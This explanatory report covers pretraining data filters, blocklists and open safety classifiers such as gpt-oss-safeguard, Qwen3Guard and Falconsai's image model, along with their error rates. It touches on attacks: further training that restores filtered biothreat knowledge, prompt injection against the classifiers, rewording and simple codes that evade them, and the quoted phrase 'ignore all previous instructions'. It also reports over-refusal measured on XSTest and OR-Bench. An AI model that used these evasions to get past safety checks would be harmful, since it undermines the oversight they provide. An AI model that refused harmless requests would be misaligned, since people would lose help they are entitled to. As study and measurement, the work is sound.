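*Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 study of filtering dangerous biology out of training data, used a word list in a more promising way. The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on topics related to biological weapons, then asked it to check that each term was relevant. They also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral evolution".

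Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the training data with no further checks. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small classifier then determined which of the remaining documents to remove. The whole process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version without the classifier, which deleted every document that matched two or more terms. C4's builders had used a similar rule, but with a threshold of one term.

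They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch with different combinations of the two versions. The final stage of training used a larger share of scientific text, so they varied the filter there separately:

| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, choices hidden | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
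| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Delete on match | Delete on match | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Delete on match | Classifier decides | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier decides | Classifier decides | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Classifier decides | Delete on match | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the filtered models showed almost no knowledge of the subject when the choices were hidden. The classifier versions worked nearly as well as outright deletion.

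Any loss of other abilities was too small to measure reliably. Deleting every document with a match lowered the average score on general tests by half a point, while the models whose filter included a classifier scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one. Much of that gain came from a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where one filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered model 47%. Removing virology papers is unlikely to make a model better at understanding stories, so differences of this size probably come from chance or from the documents that replaced the removed ones. They could also hide a real loss of a point or two.

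The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat-related text. That is a modest barrier in absolute terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. *Deep Ignorance* argues that collecting suitable text would be the harder part for an attacker. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model to suppress medical knowledge as it learned everything else. Restoring that knowledge then took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone.

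Even with the classifier, the two-stage filter made some absurd mistakes, removing a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. The researchers had set the classifier to reject a document if any part of it scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they preferred removing too much to missing something. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the main training documents, compared with 8.42% for the word list alone, so it kept about 89% of the documents that the word list would have deleted. Some of those were presumably dangerous, so the better threshold depends on how harmful a missed document is.

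A false positive matters less here than in C4, because the model can learn about basketball from thousands of other pages, whereas C4 had few pages in African American English. Filtering may also be less suited to C4's purpose. *Deep Ignorance* cites two studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful behaviour, and suggests that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on general tendencies such as rudeness. The paper presents this as speculation, but if it is right, even a perfect list of offensive words would have been a poor way to make a model polite.

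Removing less text at a time can also limit the damage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. C4's builders had already done something similar when they removed JavaScript warnings from web pages.

### Lists of web addresses

Builders of open datasets still use outside blocklists of websites. The most common seems to be UT1, a set of lists maintained by a university in Toulouse and sorted into categories such as adult sites, phishing and malware. Lucie's builders used it in 2025. *FLUX* (March 2026), a method for preparing training data, rejects every page whose domain appears in any UT1 category before looking at the text. It also searches web addresses for bad words. In its tests, pages on UT1's lists made up just 0.26% of the text, so errors in the lists would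 have little effect on the whole collection, though they could remove an entire website.

*Octen-WebGR* (October 2026) is a search model rather than a training dataset, but its builders used UT1 more carefully. They filtered its table of about 200 million web addresses using five UT1 categories, a list of addresses that spread malware, and some checks of their own. This removed 2.6% of the table, mostly adult sites. They also measured the effect on users and found that in 1.2% of their test searches for a particular site, the intended address had been removed. C4's builders could have published a similar figure for their word list.

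Copying makes these lists harder to correct. Lucie's builders relied on tags that an earlier dataset, RedPajama, had attached to web addresses using the Toulouse university's list, and did not check the current version of that list. If a website's owner had persuaded the university to remove the site, it would still have carried RedPajama's old tag, much as a person removed from a shared Twitter blocklist stayed blocked by everyone who had copied the original entry.

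### Old entries in a new use

Most of Shutterstock's entries were reasonable for filtering search suggestions. They became false positives when Google's researchers used them to decide which pages a model could learn from, because a match now removed a whole page rather than a suggestion. Shutterstock had never needed to consider whether each word justified deleting a page, and the researchers apparently did not ask, though they evidently knew what the list contained.

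*LDNOOBW V2*, a successor to the list, merges it with many other word lists from around the web. Its maintainers say the original is no longer kept up. The new list has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and the maintainers ask native speakers to review them. Until someone does, anyone who uses the new list inherits the mistakes in every list it includes.

If Shutterstock had deleted "sex" from its list in 2021, that would not have restored the missing pages to copies of C4 that people had already downloaded, or changed models already trained on those copies. Google had even built T5's vocabulary from the filtered text, so the vocabulary lacked the word and T5 represented it as "s" and "ex".

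The people who wrote the removed pages had no practical way to find out about the removal. Their pages stayed online, and they got no rejection notice like the one a blocked email can produce. An author could have checked a page against the public word list, but there was no appeals process. In response to a complaint, Shutterstock could have said that it made the list for search suggestions, and Google could have said that it had not chosen the words. Website owners now have some ability to keep their pages out of training data. Apertus's builders left out sites that had told AI companies' crawlers to stay away, and applied those requests to older copies going back to 2013. But if a filter removes a page by mistake, the owner has no comparable way to ask for it back.

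Appeals over individual pages would not have achieved much, since restoring one page among 365 million makes no difference. The people with most to lose are users whose dialect or subject the model handles badly, and many of them never wrote a web page. An audit of everything a filter removes would help them more. Dodge and colleagues could do one because the word list and the original web pages were public, and they also published a version of C4 without the word filter.

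An audit is harder when the removed text is dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* withheld its removed documents as a precaution, but published its code, a random sample of 100 terms and some examples of what the filter removed. This problem will matter more if developers begin to share such filters, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends for text about weapons and for images of child sexual abuse. Nobody should publish that material to prove that a filter works. A confidential auditor could still check the removed weapons text, as one could check Spamhaus's entries, and organisations with legal authority to handle abuse images could check those.

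## A safety classifier that reads its rules: gpt-oss-safeguard and the ROOST Model Community

gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight safety classifier that reads policy text, so a deployer can instruct it to accept a page of medical advice. C4's builders could not do this with Shutterstock's word list. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced the classifier on 29 October 2025, in two sizes and under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that had worked with OpenAI on the release for months, opened the ROOST Model Community the same day for people who use such models.

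### From policy text to label

The deployer puts a policy and the labels the model may choose from in a "developer" message, and the content to judge in a separate "user" message. The content can be a post, a request to an AI model or a whole conversation. *CourtGuard* (2026) and *SafePyramid* (2026), which both tested gpt-oss-safeguard against other classifiers, arranged their prompts this way. The deployer can also set how long the model should reason.

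The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a label. The deployer then decides whether that label blocks the content, sends it to a human reviewer or does nothing, much as Bluesky users choose what a label does.

OpenAI had developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The company gave a model policies to apply and rewarded it when its labels matched those of human experts, which taught the model to reason from a policy to a judgement.

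Older classifiers don't receive the policy as input. Their developers label thousands of examples according to a set of rules, and the classifier infers those rules from what the flagged examples have in common. Meta's Llama Guard models fall between these classifiers and gpt-oss-safeguard. They receive a list of harm categories along with the content, but according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), Meta trained and tested each model on a single set of categories, six in an early version and 13 in a later one. This works well for deployers who agree with Meta's categories. Others can edit the list, but they may have to retrain the classifier before it follows the new categories reliably.

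### Changing one sentence

OpenAI suggests that a video game forum could use gpt-oss-safeguard to find posts about cheating. Suppose the moderators of such a forum write this policy:

> Label a post "cheating" if it tells readers how to cheat in online matches. Label all other posts "allowed". Questions about how a cheat works are allowed.

A player asks how an aimbot, a program that aims for its user, can see people through walls. Under this policy the post should get the label "allowed". A month later, the moderators notice that people selling cheats are posting such questions and answering them from second accounts, so they replace the last sentence:

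> Questions about how a cheat works also count as "cheating".

The same post should now get the label "cheating", without anyone retraining the model. With an older classifier, the moderators would have had to find and relabel the questions in its training data and then retrain it. A list of banned words could have blocked "aimbot" at once, but it would also have blocked posts from players reporting someone for using one.

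The classifier should give the new label but may not, because classifiers often failed the deleted-rule tests described earlier. ROOST's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* (Ponak) treats the problem as unsolved. A model can do well on a safety benchmark because its built-in judgement happens to match the benchmark's rules, then fail when a deployer's rules differ.

The forum's edit was probably easy for the model to follow, because it made the policy stricter. A support group for drug users that wants to allow frank talk about doses would be asking the model to permit something its training may have taught it to flag. Moderators can check whether the model follows their policy by keeping a few dozen posts with known correct labels and running them through the model after every edit.

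### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compared the two versions with Safety Reasoner, with OpenAI's much larger gpt-5-thinking, and with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the general models from which OpenAI made the classifiers:

| Model | Every label right, internal test | F1 score, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 score, ToxicChat |
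|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The internal scores understate how often the models label content correctly under a single policy, because OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. If there were five policies and mistakes were independent, a model that got 86% of individual labels right would score about 47%. With ten policies, it would need to get about 93% right to reach the same score. OpenAI did not report the number of policies, so outsiders can't reliably convert its scores into accuracy on individual labels.

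Training gpt-oss-120b as a classifier raised its score on the internal test by 14 points but its scores on the two public sets by less than three. The internal test may have left more room for improvement. It may also have used policies similar to those used in training, in which case a community with unusual rules would benefit less than the internal score suggests.

An F1 score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful content that the classifier catches. A score of 80% can mean that both shares are 80%, or that the first is 70% and the second is 93%. Neither the F1 scores nor the internal test gives a false-positive rate, the figure a deployer with mostly harmless traffic most needs.

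OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. Labelling 20,000 examples at 30 seconds each takes about 167 hours, while a moderator might write a usable policy in an afternoon. A small community, or anyone facing a new kind of abuse, will therefore usually be better off writing a policy. A large company whose rules rarely change should probably train its own classifier.

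gpt-oss-safeguard is also slow and expensive to run. The larger version fits on a single H100, a high-end data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, but reasoning models can write hundreds of words or word pieces before each decision. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI reduces the computing needed by first filtering content with small, fast classifiers. If they pass on 5% of a million posts, the reasoning model has only 50,000 to judge. Because it never receives the harmful posts that the classifiers miss, OpenAI tunes the classifiers to miss as few as possible and accepts more wrong flags at that stage.

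The model's written reasoning helps deployers find mistakes in a policy, but it doesn't reliably show why the model chose a label. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy, and advises against showing the raw text to general users. People whose requests the filter declines will therefore learn why only if the deployer writes an explanation.

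Two other results deserve more testing. OpenAI tried to trick the models in a chat with user messages that contradicted their instructions. The smaller classifier resisted one such attack 51% of the time, compared with 64% for gpt-oss-20b. A spammer could try the same trick, because content under review also arrives in a user message, but OpenAI did not test it on classification. OpenAI's only test of other languages measured general knowledge rather than classification. The smaller classifier scored 82% in Spanish and 53% in Yoruba, so it may not follow a moderator's policy as well in Yoruba as in Spanish.

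### Who maintains the models and policies

Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord formed ROOST, which launched in February 2025 with $28 million, according to posts collected on ROOST's blog. IFTAS, by comparison, ran out of money. OpenAI, one of ROOST's founders, also made the classifier that ROOST now promotes and collects complaints about.

ROOST relies on partners to train the classifiers and release the weights. According to its roadmap, ROOST will not build new detection models and, as of May 2026, had not hired full-time engineers for its development team. ROOST explains in its repository that AI models are harder to develop in the open than ordinary software because they need sensitive training data and a lot of computing power.

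OpenAI was the first partner. In 2026 the community added models from the companies Zentropi, Mistral, Roblox and Musubi, and from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Ponak reports that most of the year's new open-weight safety models read a policy. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a post promotes violence, and returns the probability that the answer is yes. It has 3 billion parameters, can run on a single consumer graphics card and, unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, accepts images.

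Outsiders can write policies much more easily than they can build models. ROOST hosts "policy packs", written policies that anyone can contribute and others can copy. They resemble shared blocklists more closely than the classifiers do, because people can read them and argue over individual sentences. In March 2026 OpenAI contributed six policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and violent roleplay. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) credits Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, and the organisation everyone.ai with advising on them. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist content online, contributed another.

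ROOST (2026) advises deployers to check that a pack works with their own system, because packs differ in structure. A copied pack, like a copied Twitter blocklist, may also never receive later corrections.

Anyone can report an error by opening an issue in the repository, posting in a discussion or joining an online meeting. ROOST's *Meetings* lists half-hour "office hours" for the Model Community every other Wednesday, for answering questions. The groups for ROOST's two main software projects hold meetings where members make decisions, but the Model Community's entry lists no such meetings.

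Users report errors in the model's weights to OpenAI, which trained them. OpenAI has promised to consider user feedback in future releases, but it decides what to change and when. Roblox revised Sentinel, its tool that looks for signs of child grooming across many messages, after hearing from the community. ROOST reports that version 2.0 is easier to install and test and shows reviewers more about why it flagged a case. These changes are useful, but they don't settle disputes over particular flags.

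ROOST's *Project Roles* gives maintainers day-to-day decisions about the software that ROOST hosts. ROOST appoints the first maintainers and can replace them. A technical committee appointed by ROOST's board sets the general direction. Other community members have no formal powers, but ROOST consults them in "discussions, vibe checks, and open meetings". The same arrangement presumably covers changes to policy packs. If so, it is much like the process for Shutterstock's word list.

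ROOST argues that the right to copy its projects limits its power, since unhappy contributors can leave and continue the work elsewhere. This applies to gpt-oss-safeguard too. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* promises that nobody can withdraw the release, so users are safe from the kind of price rise that ended Block Party's Twitter tools. But retraining a copy takes skill and money, and few people who find a mistake in the model will have both.

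Deployers have a better remedy because they can edit the policy. If gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flags posts about breast cancer, a forum's moderators can add a sentence that allows such posts and have a working fix the same day, without permission from OpenAI or ROOST. MAPS and Spamhaus subscribers could also exempt a sender locally, but one sentence in a policy can cover every similar post. Other deployers benefit only if the moderators share the change.

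None of these routes is meant for the person whose post or request the filter blocked. ROOST deliberately leaves out tools for end users, including ones for reporting problems. A deployer could handle appeals with ROOST's review software, Coop, which records moderators' decisions, but the deployer decides whether to offer them. A user with a complaint about gpt-oss-safeguard has to find out who is running it, and may not know that a classifier was involved.

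On 8 December 2025, ROOST and OpenAI held a hackathon in San Francisco with Hugging Face, the website where most developers download open-weight models. It drew 75 people from companies, universities and non-profits, and OpenAI offered up to $50,000 in credits for using its models. One team built an assistant to help moderators review cases and appeals, according to *Open Collaboration in Action* by Chang, Jernite and Shen. Another asked gpt-oss-safeguard whether controversial statements were "good" without giving it a policy, to expose the preferences it had learned in training. Outsiders could never run that sort of check on Spamhaus's secret criteria.

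ROOST has been slower to measure errors. It acknowledged in May 2026 that its members lacked reliable benchmarks for comparing safety models, and in November it launched a study of how accurately existing tools detect images of child sexual abuse.

In the Model Community, outsiders share policies and advise on models that companies maintain, so it would be misleading to call the models themselves community-maintained. The policy packs are closer to fitting that description, but OpenAI wrote the best-known set.

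### The argument for community-governed safety

A few days after the release, Giada Pistilli, Hugging Face's principal ethicist, and her colleague Lucie-Aimée Kaffee made a related criticism in *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025). They welcomed gpt-oss-safeguard but pointed out that OpenAI had kept its own policies and examples private. Anyone could now inspect how the model reasons about a rule, but outsiders still couldn't see the rules OpenAI applies to its own users.

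They argue that when a few companies write the rules in private, their blind spots turn up everywhere, and the people affected can't see, contest or repair the failures. They also argue that safety depends on context, so a single company can't decide what is safe for everyone. They want researchers and communities to develop benchmarks and definitions of harm together, and they propose public registries of safeguards and a role for outsiders in governing them. In *Preserving Agency*, an earlier Hugging Face essay, Pistilli similarly asks developers to treat users as partners in designing protections instead of passive recipients.

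The case for open rules is strong. Researchers could show how C4's filter affected African American English because its word list was public. Spamhaus's secrecy makes its error rate impossible to check. Policy packs are also a step towards a public registry. OpenAI's teen policies made a few rules public, though the company says they don't reflect its full internal policies.

Outside participation has a weaker record. Volunteers ran Block Bot and The Bad Space for people whom large platforms had failed to protect, but both lists had wrong entries and disputes over who belonged on them. Pistilli and Kaffee don't explain who would decide when two communities define harm differently, or how a person would contest a flag. Letting each deployer choose a policy avoids the conflict over definitions but leaves appeals to the deployer, who may have little reason to care about a stranger's complaint.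 Hugging Face has an interest in the outcome, since it hosts open models and is a founding member of ROOST.

### One image classifier with 90.5 million monthly downloads

The most popular open safety classifier, Falconsai's image classifier, is much simpler than gpt-oss-safeguard. It labels a picture "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Chang and colleagues called it the second most downloaded model on Hugging Face in December 2025, with 90.5 million downloads a month, compared with about 40,000 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Its publisher, Falcons AI, is a company in the United Arab Emirates, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* (2025).

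Downloads are a poor measure of how many people depend on a model, because one automated system can download the same file every time it starts. A 2026 copy of the model's page showed only 6.2 million downloads a month, but it is unlikely that 93% of its users had left. On Replicate, a service that runs models for its customers, the classifier had run 154.8 million times, according to Falconsai's page there. The classifier is clearly in heavy use, but neither figure shows what share of websites rely on it, whereas bounce messages revealed Spamhaus's share of email filtering.

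Falconsai's *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification* says the company trained the model on about 80,000 images, which it has not published. The page reports an accuracy of 98.04% but no false-positive rate. The test's speed and duration imply that it covered 16,000 images, so the model misclassified about 314. If half the images were explicit and the errors were split evenly between explicit and harmless images, the model would wrongly flag about 2% of harmless ones. On a website where 1% of images are explicit, about two out of three flags would then be wrong. The true share could be higher or lower, but the model's page doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

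A website that wants to allow images the model flags, such as paintings of nudes, can raise the score needed for a flag, but it can't write an exception for them. Correcting such mistakes requires new training. In *False positives on Coffee cup images*, a discussion about another free image classifier, a user reported that it was flagging cups of coffee. The maintainer promised to add the pictures to the next training set, and the user, whose project already relied on the model, asked when the new version would be ready.

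Falconsai's users waited longer. One user's discussion about *nsfw_image_detection*, titled "False positives", was still open seven months later. That doesn't prove the company ignored the complaint, but when another user asked in May 2024 whether a bigger model was coming, the company replied "Not in the works currently" (breadlicker45, in *Will a bigger model be trained?*).

A successor did eventually appear. Falconsai (2026) says that it trained the new edition partly to stop false positives on classical art and medical images, which suggests that the original had trouble with both:

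| | Original model | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | About 80,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Accuracy in the company's tests | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| How to get it | Download without an account | Log in, share contact details and use an access token |
| Monthly downloads on copies of the model pages | 6,164,908 | 711 |

The company doesn't say whether it tested both models on the same images, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The new edition may also have just been released when it had 711 downloads. Still, the original was being downloaded more than 8,000 times as often, and the login requirement makes switching harder. A program that downloads the old model automatically will keep doing so until somebody changes its settings, and the website's operators have little reason to check if they never hear from the people whose pictures it blocks.

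## How often open safety classifiers are wrong, and how they can be corrupted

On common benchmarks, the best open safety classifiers for text miss about one harmful request in ten and wrongly flag 4% to 9% of harmless ones. Deployers can't count on those rates, because similar classifiers miss most harmful requests when the rules or the wording are unfamiliar. The benchmarks also contain many labels a reasonable person could dispute.

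### Error rates in recent comparisons

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 open classifiers on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them harmful. Three large language models voted on each label. PolyGuard, built by academic researchers and the institute Ai2, did best, missing 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagging 9.1% of harmless ones. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 88%, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model 87% and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard 86%. A program that flagged every prompt would have scored about 73%. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 67%, mostly because it missed harmful prompts, and Google's ShieldGemma scored 60%, mostly because it flagged harmless ones.

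This test probably overstates how well the leading classifiers perform. The harmful prompts came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from real conversations with chatbots, so a classifier could partly tell them apart by style. One of the three labelling models also belongs to Alibaba's Qwen family, and PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard were both built from Qwen models. Related models may classify prompts in similar ways. PolyGuard's F1 score fell from 91% to under 5% when the prompts were disguised with simple codes.

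*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI, covering 13 languages and regional variants. Language models wrote requests that broke or respected each rule, then rewrote them in official-sounding language that made violations harder to spot. Five language models labelled the results, and the researchers kept a request only if at least four agreed. Human raters checked a sample and agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time.

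| Classifier | Direct requests: harmful missed | Direct requests: harmless flagged | Reworded requests: harmful missed | Reworded requests: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66% | 3% | 97% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70% | 4% | 84% | 1% |
| Nemotron guard | 41% | 16% | 86% | 0% |
| PolyGuard | 33% | 22% | 79% | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 56% | 6% | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 6% | 27% | 28% | 0% |

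The researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each request, while the other classifiers in the table relied on their own categories. Some of their misses are therefore due to differences in rules, since a classifier trained to detect violence and fraud can't be expected to flag a breach of a regulation that wasn't in its training. But different rules can't explain why Llama Guard 3 caught 34% of violations in the direct requests and only 3% in the reworded ones, because both sets of requests broke the same rules.

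The smallest Llama Guard 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, flagged about 45% of harmful requests and about 45% of harmless ones, so it did no better than chance. Neither comparison included IBM's Granite Guardian, another open classifier.

Developers tend to get better results in their own tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its smaller classifier missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones, averaged over seven English benchmarks. These rates are plausible for those benchmarks, but a deployer with unusual rules should expect results closer to BabelSafe's.

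### Tests for false refusals

Early safety tests mostly measured whether a model or filter caught harmful requests, so it could score well by refusing too much. Röttger and colleagues published XSTest in 2024 to measure mistaken refusals of safe requests. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), it has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts contain alarming words in innocent contexts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of the word "kill" in a question about ending a computer process.

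The best classifiers now classify most of these prompts correctly. That paper's classifier reached an F1 score of 95.6% on XSTest in July 2026. A successor described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) flagged 4% of the safe prompts, which would be ten of the 250. Because there are so few prompts, its true rate on similar questions could be from about 2% to 7%.

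OR-Bench is a much larger test of the same kind. Its builders generated the prompts automatically and used a filter to remove those that were really harmful. *DDOR* (2026), which promotes a rival method, tested that filter and found that it let through 28% of harmful prompts, so a classifier that flags an OR-Bench prompt may sometimes be right. The share of OR-Bench that is harmful could be higher or lower than 28%, because it also depends on how many harmful prompts reached the filter.

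*PGuard* (2026) tested classifiers on harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. Averaged across the two, one version of its own classifier flagged 6.1% of the prompts, while two competitors flagged 17.4% and 22.4%. It also ran a more useful test on harmless text from real traffic, where its classifiers flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of users' queries, fewer than Qwen3Guard did. That is roughly twice the rate in the worked example near the start, where most flags were already wrong.

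Some of the remaining mistakes closely resemble those of a word list. *GLiGuard* reports that its classifier wrongly flagged prompts that used "charge", "punish" or "burn it down" figuratively, as well as harmless requests that began with "ignore all previous instructions", a phrase common in attempts to trick chatbots.

### Different rules or plain mistakes

Classifiers that flag similar amounts of text can still flag different text. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put 346 harmful questions to five open models, each under four conditions, and ran three classifiers on the answers. The third was WildGuard, another Ai2 classifier.

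| Subject of the question | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by ShieldGemma | Flagged by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma has rules on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material but none on fraud, which explains why it flagged almost no answers about scams. That gap doesn't explain why ShieldGemma flagged twice as many answers about chemical weapons as Llama Guard 3 did. One of them probably makes more mistakes there, but the study had no human safety labels to show which.

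The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two classifiers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged items at random at its usual rate. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard scored 0.66. Given their flag rates, this means they agreed on about 90% of answers, most of which neither flagged. Of the answers that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on only about 56%. ShieldGemma scored lower with each of the other two, at 0.47 and 0.48.

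*MUSE* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from different rules about what counts as harmful. It compared WildGuard with a language model acting as judge on 290 turns from conversations designed to draw out harmful answers. The two agreed on 62% of turns when the judge counted only full compliance as harmful, and on 78% when it also counted partial compliance. The treatment of partial answers, many of them fiction or role-play, therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the disagreement. The rest could come from mistakes or subtler differences in the rules, and the proportions would probably differ for other classifiers.

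Other disagreements are clearly errors. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Llama Guard 3 labelled 45% of empty responses unsafe, although no sensible policy forbids them. It was apparently classifying the user's request instead of the missing answer.

Benchmarks also apply different rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives WildGuard an F1 score of 89% on NVIDIA's Aegis benchmark and 72% on OpenAI's moderation set, while ShieldGemma scores 70% and 82% respectively. Aegis labels borderline prompts more strictly, which suits WildGuard. A deployer who picks a classifier by its benchmark ranking is therefore also picking that benchmark's rules, and may not realise it. *CourtGuard* had to change some benchmark labels to compare results under a single policy.

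Better instructions could remove some of this disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement, which are labellers misapplying the task, rules not covering the case, and people holding different values. Training labellers helps with the first, and clearer rules help with the second. Neither will settle whether a frank answer about sexual behaviour is acceptable, because people may understand each other and still hold different values.

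### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose settings

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the deployer's rules. A deployer can treat this content as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting). The strict setting might suit a homework helper for children, and the loose one might suit a tool for criminal lawyers.

Alibaba's team created the "controversial" label from disagreements between models. They split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one stricter than the other. Each pair then classified the other half, and the team marked an example "controversial" when the two models disagreed. The label therefore identifies examples that Alibaba's models classified differently depending on the training mix, which may be quite different from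 the examples a deployer's community disagrees about.

The team compared a version of the 4-billion-parameter classifier with and without the extra label:

| Benchmark | F1 score without the label | F1 score, strict | F1 score, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1% | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 70.2% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
| Aegis | 86.1% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard's test set | 87.7% | 88.5% | 84.5% |

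Every score here rose with the right setting, by about ten points on the two more permissive benchmarks, and fell with the wrong one. Alibaba's headline average for its largest version, 90.0% on English prompts, uses whichever setting did better on each benchmark. With one setting throughout, the average is about 86%, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0%. A deployer could come close to 90.0% by labelling a few hundred of its own prompts and trying both settings on them, but should not assume that it will.

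### Languages, dialects and identity terms

The choice of setting matters more outside English. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes results on RTP-LX, a benchmark of toxic prompts in about 40 languages:

| Classifier | English | Arabic | Average of 30 less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93.9% | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| NVIDIA's NemoGuard | 95.4% | 21.1% | 35.7% |
| PolyGuard | 91.2% | 84.9% | 78.6% |
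| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 92.1% | 88.4% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 74.8% | 43.5% | 43.9% |

These are F1 scores. WildGuard's score of 17.3% in Arabic means it caught fewer than one harmful prompt in ten, if every prompt it flagged was really harmful. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard show that training in many languages can close most of the gap. But switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose lowered its score by 17 points in English and 45 in Arabic. Its developers may have tuned the middle label mainly on English and Chinese, which make up almost half of the training data. An Arabic forum that chose the loose setting to allow freer discussion would lose far more protection than an English one.

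Safety systems do not always work best in English. In TRACE, 17 of the 18 classifiers did better on Chinese prompts than on English ones. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested chatbots' own refusals, without separate classifiers, and found that 22 of 61 model configurations were easier to trick in English than in languages with little training data. But *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which covered African languages, found that every family of classifiers it tested scored highest in English, and warned that English results misrepresent performance in other languages.

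A classifier can also learn to flag text because of the language it is written in. While building *HaloGuard 1.0*, its developers at first translated only the harmful training examples. The classifier learned to associate non-Latin writing with harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. The developers fixed this by also translating matching harmless examples. Any project that collects examples from a language's speakers through abuse reports risks the same problem, because people mostly send in harmful ones.

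The evidence on dialect mostly comes from older classifiers and neighbouring kinds of model:

- In a 2019 study described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), models trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive.
- *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that a popular emotion classifier wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of those in African American English.
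- Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Their agreement with human preferences was 4% lower, on average, for text in African American English.

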